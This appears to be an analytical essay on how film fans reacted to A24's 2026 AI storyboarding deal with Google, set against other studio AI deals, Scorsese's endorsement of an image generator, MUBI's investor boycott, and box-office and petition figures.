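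Disney's deal with OpenAI lasted little more than three months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported on 24 March that OpenAI was closing Sora to simplify its product range, six months after launching it as a separate app. The companies had never completed the deal and no money had changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026).

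Daniel Kwan had said that Disney's deal with OpenAI blindsided Hollywood, and Cassidy (2026) called it controversial in the headline of *Disney Exits Controversial OpenAI Deal*. It is much harder to find out what ordinary Disney fans thought. Their reaction would be a useful comparison, because Disney may be the only other company whose name sells films as A24's does. In *The popular alternative pt. 1*, Russell quotes Ken Fox, whose firm Stripes had invested in A24, as claiming that more than 60 per cent of people who see an A24 film in a cinema go because it is an A24 film. Fox said that only Disney tests the same way. He had an investment to promote, and he did not explain how anyone had measured this.

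Still, loyalty to a company's name doesn't seem enough to cause a revolt, since Disney's AI deal didn't set off one as large. Perhaps that's because many Disney fans are attached to the characters, and the deal offered them a new way to play with them. The Google deal offered A24's fans nothing they could use, and it involved the part of filmmaking they admired the company for. This fits the view that fans' loyalty matters most when AI threatens the thing they are loyal to. But there is too little evidence about Disney's fans to prove it, and the Disney deal collapsed before they had much time to react.

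Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, is a better test of whether a deal's terms determine how angry people get. Meyer (2024), in *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*, reports that Runway would train a model on the studio's catalogue for Lionsgate's filmmakers to use. VentureBeat's *Runway inks deal with Lionsgate* puts that catalogue at more than 20,000 film and television titles and mentions that Google was one of Runway's backers.

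According to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*, Lionsgate meant to use the model for storyboarding, editing and special effects, and one of its executives expected savings of "millions and millions of dollars". Lionsgate handed over the kind of material that A24 withheld from Google. It also spoke openly of cutting costs, whereas Belsky criticised AI developers for marketing their tools as a way to do so.

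Filmmakers responded with "horror" to Lionsgate's deal with Runway, according to PetaPixel's *AI Video Generator Runway Partners With Major Hollywood Studio*. One was disgusted by the promise of "capital-efficient content creation opportunities". Another person wondered how Lionsgate's directors and actors felt about the studio feeding their work to an AI model. These complaints about jobs and training data apply more directly to Lionsgate than to A24. Neither person accused Lionsgate of betraying its character, probably because few people thought of the studio as having a particular character.

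Judging by the terms alone, Lionsgate's deal should have drawn more anger than A24's. It does not seem to have, although nobody counted the angry posts in either case. The 21 months between the deals also make a difference. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026. Lionsgate might have faced a much angrier public if it had made its deal later.

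Netflix bought InterPositive in the same year as the Google deal, so a change in public mood is less likely to explain the difference. Ben Affleck had founded the company four years earlier. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) describes a firm of about a dozen people whose software adjusts colours, applies effects and reframes shots after filming. The software can also replace a background or correct bad lighting, according to Hypebeast's *Google DeepMind Partners With A24 to Build AI Filmmaking Tools*.

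The price Netflix paid for InterPositive first came from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) said that Netflix had paid less than $600 million in cash and would pay more if InterPositive met certain targets. SentiSense's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Startup for $587 Million* cites a later securities filing, which shows that nearly all of the $600 million was cash.

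No Film School's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Backed Startup* expressed surprise rather than anger at the purchase, and noted that Affleck had recently attracted attention for rejecting the idea that AI would replace creative workers. Netflix subscribers can cancel as easily as AAA24 members, so having a membership can't by itself explain A24's trouble. People mostly pay Netflix for its large selection, and few would wear its logo to show their taste in directors.

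The software also differed. InterPositive's tools repair or alter footage that a crew has already shot, while A24 Labs was working on storyboards, which are part of deciding what to shoot. Netflix had a well-known filmmaker to speak for its tools, while A24 had a technology executive. Salon's explanation fits the case, but one based on these differences would fit almost as well.

Other film companies also drew criticism. The Week's *Google* summarises a WIRED article by John Semley that places the A24 deal in a "line of controversial marriages" between Silicon Valley and Hollywood, which had already made viewers and film workers uneasy. A24 was unusual mainly because so many of the complaints came from people who had loved the company.

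### Scorsese's storyboards

Martin Scorsese endorsed AI for the same job, storyboarding, only weeks before the Google deal. He became an adviser to Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes an image generator called FLUX, and appeared in a video for the company. Mouriquand (2026), in *R-AI-ging Bull*, quotes him as saying that he had made his own storyboards for 70 years and had always had trouble showing a cast and crew what he saw in his head. He said he had tested the software on one scene and found it "creatively freeing". He added that it let the team move faster at a stage when "time costs money".

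The usual arguments for the A24 deal should have made this easy to defend, since a director was choosing a tool for his own drawings and nobody had ordered him to use it. Some people did defend him on those grounds, and one wrote that visualising ideas before a shoot was "exactly where this kind of tool makes sense".

Many others were furious. Karla Ortiz, an artist who has worked on several Marvel films, accused Scorsese of throwing every storyboard artist he had worked with "under the bus". Ortiz thought the models had probably learned from those artists' drawings, and called it disgusting to use "his legacy and power for this". The director Boots Riley speculated, without offering evidence, that Scorsese had done it for the money. Others called the endorsement a betrayal, the word some fans would use about A24.

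The Scorsese case supports Barmack's explanation better than any of the studio deals does. Scorsese is one of the most respected directors alive, and people attacked him for giving Black Forest Labs his approval. The case also suggests that protecting directors' freedom of choice would not have satisfied A24's critics, because Scorsese had chosen freely.

Salon's explanation needs some adjustment to fit Scorsese, whose admirers have not confused a distributor with an artist, since he made the films himself. But his name, like A24's, stood for a certain idea of cinema. Critics called him a hypocrite, citing his old complaint that Marvel films are not cinema, much as A24's critics quoted Parsons against the company.

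Scorsese's fans had nothing to cancel, so his case doesn't show whether such anger costs anyone money. The terms of his arrangement are also mostly unknown. Mouriquand mentions other famous directors who have taken up AI, including James Cameron, who joined the board of Stability AI in 2024, but does not compare the reactions to them. A comparison could show whether Cameron's admirers were less upset, since he has always been associated with new technology.

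### MUBI and Sequoia Capital

The closest parallel is MUBI, a British company that streams, distributes and produces art films, though its case does not involve AI filmmaking. The A.V. Club's *Mubi's ties to private equity and Israel cost the streamer 200,000 subscribers* recalls that MUBI's tote bags were fashionable in 2024, that *The Substance* was its big hit, and that a trade-press article in May 2025 described its wish to be "cooler than A24". At the end of that month, MUBI took $100 million from Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley investment firm. Tavlin's *Who Is Mubi For?* puts Sequoia's stake at 10 per cent.

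Sequoia had also invested in Kela, an Israeli military-technology company, during the war in Gaza. In June a post on X called for a boycott of MUBI, and the campaign group Film Workers for Palestine spread the idea on Instagram. On 8 July the group asked MUBI to condemn Sequoia publicly, remove the Sequoia partner Andrew Reed from its board and adopt an ethical policy for future investments.

Filmmakers connected with MUBI repeated those demands in a letter that Variety published on 30 July. *Thirty filmmakers demand that Mubi not be linked to the genocide* (Miquel, 2025) reported more than 35 signatories, including Aki Kaurismäki, Radu Jude and Miguel Gomes. TheWrap's *Open Letter Criticizing Mubi’s Israel Ties Nearly Doubles Signatories After CEO’s Response* reported that the number grew to 63, and then to 107 after MUBI's chief executive replied in August.

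MUBI's partners and staff also objected. The organisation Girls In Film ended a seven-year collaboration with the company, according to Caligari's *More than 35 filmmakers affiliated with Mubi publish an open letter*. About 200 of MUBI's roughly 400 employees wanted it to return the money.

MUBI's first public statement said only that individual investors' beliefs did not reflect its own views. Inside the company, chief executive Efe Cakarel dismissed the criticism as "trolling", according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, which summarises a Vulture report. He took the criticism more seriously in an open letter of 14 August, printed in TheWrap's *Mubi CEO Clarifies Relationship With Investor Sequoia Capital Over Israeli Military Ties*. He wrote that MUBI's profits did not fund Kela or any other company in Sequoia's portfolio, and that Sequoia had no authority over MUBI's programming. He promised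 an ethical funding policy, an advisory council of artists, and a fund for artists at risk.

He did not meet the other two demands, and he kept the money, saying that returning it would have meant mass lay-offs. The campaigners welcomed the idea of a policy but asked what good an artists' council would be if MUBI was already ignoring the artists who had signed the letter. In 2026, A24's promise to give artists a voice had a similar weakness.

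The first published estimate of MUBI's losses was more than 10,000 subscribers. Screen Daily, citing a Wall Street Journal report from April 2026, says MUBI lost more than 200,000 in the second half of 2025, about one in seven, and ended the year with nearly 1.2 million when it had hoped for 2 million. That loss is net of new sign-ups and includes people who left for other reasons, such as disappointment with the films. But Cakarel accepted that the loss of subscribers was "very real". The service then recovered to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, while it was distributing four of the five Oscar nominees for best international film.

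MUBI's experience is good evidence that people who identify with an art-film company will punish it over an investor, even when the investor has no say in the films. According to The A.V. Club, Vulture traced the backlash to how MUBI had built its following. The company had attracted educated cinephiles with message boards and comment sections, and many people who liked its left-wing films and documentaries were also pro-Palestinian. Sequoia's investment offended them on an issue they had cared about before subscribing.

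The comparison with MUBI can't show how much harm A24 should have expected. People accused MUBI of profiting from a war in which thousands were dying, a much more serious charge than helping Google to draw storyboards. The campaign against MUBI also had an organisation, a list of demands and 107 named supporters, while the protest against A24 had mostly anonymous fans and a petition with a few hundred signatures. Streaming is central to MUBI's business, whereas A24 earns most of its money elsewhere.

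### What A24's fans had let pass

A24's fans hardly noticed when the studio took money from Thrive Capital, an investor in OpenAI, in June 2024. The A.V. Club notes that Thrive also had ties to Israel's military, yet A24 drew far less anger than MUBI did a year later. So A24's fans cannot have been objecting to every technology investor.

Fans did object when A24 brought AI into its own work. They attacked A24 Labs in August 2025, when no new investor was involved and *Backrooms* was not yet in cinemas. According to the Daily Dot, many thought the plans undermined what A24 had stood for since its founding. The anger in 2026 therefore did not depend on *Backrooms*. Boardroom suggests that A24 had seemed like a place that could resist AI as it spread everywhere else. Fans could have felt that way long before they heard of Parsons.

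*Backrooms* probably made the protest larger, and it gave critics better material because they could quote the director of A24's biggest hit instead of describing the company's values themselves. Mouriquand had contrasted Parsons with Scorsese on 4 June, so film writers were treating Parsons as a leading opponent of AI before anyone outside the companies knew about the Google deal. The announcement then aligned A24 with Scorsese's position on AI.

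Growing worry about AI could partly explain why fans protested in 2026 but not in the summer of 2024. It cannot fully explain the difference, because fans had attacked A24's AI-generated posters for *Civil War* in April 2024, two months before they ignored Thrive's investment. The posters were on Instagram, but fans would have had to read the financial news to learn what else Thrive owned. Everyone knew Google, and the companies announced its investment together with a plan to build AI tools for A24's filmmakers.

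## July to December 2026: what the protest changed

The protest does not seem to have changed the Google deal. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the companies had revised its terms, published the clause protecting A24's library or promised directors a right to refuse the tools. A24 apparently still held the position Gonzalez reported on 26 June, that it would rather have a seat at the table.

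A24 Labs does not appear to have released its storyboard application either, and no film is publicly known to have used it. A director could have tried it privately, but it probably played no part in the films A24 released that autumn, including any that protesters boycotted. Getting from storyboards to a finished film usually takes a year or more, so the directors had almost certainly planned those films before June.

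A24 kept courting film lovers. In late September it joined Sony and The New York Times in the bidding for Letterboxd, a website where people log and review films. A24 would have had less reason to bid if it expected cinephiles to shun it, although the site would also suit A24 Labs' plan to find new audiences. In November nss magazine reported growing rumours that someone might buy A24 itself. Those rumours are weak evidence, but they give no reason to think the protest had reduced the company's value.

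### What the directors did

At San Diego Comic-Con in July, where the director Adam Wingard and his cast were promoting the action film *Onslaught*, someone asked what they thought of A24 using AI storyboards. Wingard answered "next question", and none of the four actors beside him added anything, according to mxdwn's *Adam Wingard Shuts Down A24’s AI Storyboard Question During ‘Onslaught’ SDCC Panel* (2026).

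mxdwn took this as support for human art, partly because Wingard also talked about basing the story on his experience as the father of a three-year-old. Two words are not enough to support that reading. He may dislike the deal and have kept quiet because A24 had helped to produce his film, or he may just not have wanted AI to take over the panel. Either way, the deal had become an awkward subject for a director with a film to sell.

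Kane Parsons had more power to hurt A24. That summer Puck, a news site that covers Hollywood, ran the headline "Can A24 Keep Kane Parsons?" A24 would have had to worry about losing him even without the Google deal, because a director whose first film had taken more than $300 million could expect offers from every big studio. In early December A24 had a second *Backrooms* film in development, but that does not mean Parsons will direct it.

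No filmmaker is publicly known to have left A24 over the deal or demanded a contract term on AI. Parsons came closest when he said in June that he would keep Google's resources away from *Backrooms*. A24's schedule still includes films by Alex Garland, Halina Reijn and Sean Durkin, but many of its directors had probably committed to their projects before June, and breaking a signed contract is expensive.

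Private demands are harder to rule out. The protest may have led some directors to ask for a clause about AI storyboards in their contracts, but lawyers and agents negotiate those contracts in confidence, so nobody outside the negotiations would know.

### Signatures and memberships

The petition *End A24's partnership with Google to Develop AI tools* had 397 signatures on 6 August, a little over six weeks after it went up, or about one for every 420 members of the A24 fan group on Facebook. Many angry fans had probably never heard of the petition, and some who had already cancelled a membership might have seen little point in signing, so the count is closer to a minimum than an estimate of how many people objected. Still, a petition with wide support would normally have spread much further by then.

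Cancelled memberships would be a better measure, but A24 still does not seem to have published a total for AAA24. The scheme was still running around the release of *Onslaught* in September. Creepy Catalog's *Adam Wingard Says ‘Onslaught’ Is a ‘VERY American Film’ on American Soil* quotes a letter that Wingard wrote to A24 members, but the letter doesn't show how many members remained.

If all 397 signers had been members paying $10 a month, and all had cancelled, A24 would have lost less than $48,000 a year in fees. About 625,000 members would have to cancel for a year before the lost fees matched Google's $75 million. That is more than three times the number of subscribers MUBI lost in the second half of 2025.

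Members are worth more to A24 than their fees, because they also buy merchandise and recommend films to their friends. But A24 presumably pays cinemas for the free seats, so members who see every film may bring in little from fees alone. They are also likely to be among the most devoted fans. A24 could therefore lose some of its most committed supporters without losing much money, and the harm would come later, if they stopped recommending its films.

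### The films released after 22 June

A24's first release after the announcement was Olivia Wilde's *The Invite*, which it distributed in the United States from 26 June. Anger at the deal was still fresh, but the film also faced competition from *Toy Story 5* and *Supergirl*. Coyle (2026), in *Big-budget ‘Supergirl’ is among DC Studios’ worst flops for an opening weekend*, reported that *Supergirl* came a distant second to *Toy Story 5*. Since even a Warner Bros. superhero film did so badly that weekend, a smaller film could have done poorly without a boycott.

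The poor box office of *Onslaught* is the strongest apparent evidence for a boycott. The film cost $15 million and opened in 1,918 American cinemas on 4 September, but took only $1.9 million in its first weekend, according to The Numbers' *Onslaught (2026)*. By 8 October it had earned about $3.5 million worldwide, less than a quarter of its budget.

But A24 had released a similar failure before the Google deal. *The Front Room*, a horror film, opened on the first Friday of September 2024 and did even worse per cinema than *Onslaught*. SlashFilm's *A24's Latest Horror Movie Is A Bloody Box Office Trainwreck* reported that its opening was among the 20 worst ever for a film on more than 2,000 screens. The Ankler described several other independent films that flopped in autumn 2025. The table compares these openings with that of *Onslaught*. The averages for the 2025 films are calculated from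 the published totals.

| Film | Distributor | Opened | First weekend | Cinemas or screens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Front Room* | A24 | September 2024 | $1.58 million | 2,095 | $756 |
| *The Smashing Machine* | A24 | October 2025 | $5.8 million | 3,345 | About $1,730 |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | Roadside Attractions | October 2025 | $0.89 million | 1,331 | About $670 |
| *Die My Love* | MUBI | November 2025 | $2.6 million | Nearly 2,000 | About $1,300 |
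| *Christy* | Black Bear | November 2025 | $1.3 million | 2,100 | About $620 |
| *Onslaught* | A24 | September 2026 | $1.91 million | 1,918 | $998 |

*Onslaught* falls in the middle of this group, but these films all disappointed, so the table shows only that such openings were fairly common before the Google deal. *Onslaught* also had strong competition. According to 2 News' *Film Review*, *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* led the box office for a sixth straight weekend with $18 million, and Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* made $13 million.

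*Onslaught* compares less well with *Death of a Unicorn*, which also cost A24 $15 million but opened to $5.8 million in 2025 and took $15.96 million worldwide, according to Looper's *The Real Reasons These A24 Movies Flopped*. At roughly $12 a ticket, the protest would have had to keep more than 300,000 people away from *Onslaught* on its first weekend to account for the difference in openings. That seems very unlikely, since its petition had only a few hundred signatures. A simpler explanation is that *Death of a Unicorn* was a comedy starring Jenna Ortega and Paul Rudd.

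The drop in the second weekend does not look like the result of a boycott either. Takings fell by 86 per cent. A24 had cut the number of cinemas by about a third, but average takings per cinema still fell by nearly four-fifths. People who refuse to see A24's films would be missing from both weekends, so they would lower the opening takings without making the later fall much steeper. A drop like this more often happens because people who saw the film did not recommend it.

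Within six weeks of *Onslaught*, A24 had released two hits. Lance Oppenheim's *Primetime* opened on 25 September and had taken about $47 million in North America by early December. *You Can See Everything*, a documentary Oppenheim made with Nathan Fielder, opened on 16 October and took about $97 million in North America and $119 million worldwide. Only *Backrooms* has earned A24 more in North America, and about $100 million of that film's worldwide total came after the Google announcement. A24 produced both autumn films, so a fan boycotting the company had as much reason to avoid them as to avoid *Onslaught*.

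These hits rule out a boycott large enough to stop A24 from filling cinemas, but not a smaller one. If 100,000 fans had refused to see *You Can See Everything*, the film would have lost about $1.2 million, or just over 1 per cent of its North American takings. Nobody could detect a loss that small, because nobody can know exactly how much the film would have taken without the protest. Fielder also has a following from television, many of whom may not care which company released his film.

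Box-office forecasts would help a little in detecting a boycott, since forecasters allow for a film's stars, advertising and competition. The Numbers gives a budget for *Onslaught* but no forecast. Forecasters also rely partly on surveys of which upcoming films people want to see. If many fans had decided by August to skip *Onslaught*, the forecast would have been lower, and the film could have met it despite the boycott.

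A24 could use its own records to check whether cancellations jumped after 22 June, and whether the remaining members claimed fewer free tickets than they had for similar films a year earlier. Its next release, Jesse Eisenberg's *The Debut*, was due on 11 December, but the film's takings would be as hard to interpret as those of *Onslaught*.

### How common the protesters' views were

Many Americans shared the protesters' general unease about AI. In the Pew survey that began on 22 June, about half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI.

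Young people's attitudes to AI had also worsened quickly. Litman writes that Gallup's April survey found Gen Z's excitement about AI down "14%" in a year. He presumably means percentage points, which would be a fall from about 36 per cent to 22. He also puts the gap in trust between Gen Z and millennials at 14 points. He does not give the sample sizes or the wording of the questions, so these figures deserve less weight than Pew's.

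None of these questions was about films, so Pew's and Gallup's results can't show how many people agreed with the protesters about A24. Even a person who likes AI at work might want artists to do without it. A useful survey would ask filmgoers whether they object to AI storyboards as well as AI actors, and whether they have ever skipped a film because it used AI.

Litman looks for an answer in the films young people watch, including *Backrooms*, Curry Barker's *Obsession*, which cost $750,000 and took more than $300 million worldwide, and *Iron Lung*, which the YouTuber Markiplier paid for and distributed himself. He thinks these films succeeded because their directors had a distinctive voice and a community that trusted them, and that automated production removes both. He may well be right about why people liked the films, but that doesn't show that the same people would refuse to see a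 film because its director had planned it with AI. Barker himself had agreed to make *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre* for A24.

People's answers to polls about AI are also a poor guide to their behavior. If many young people use AI tools they distrust, as Litman suggests, many could dislike the Google deal and still buy a ticket to an A24 film. Judging by the petition and the autumn's box office, this response was probably more common than a boycott.
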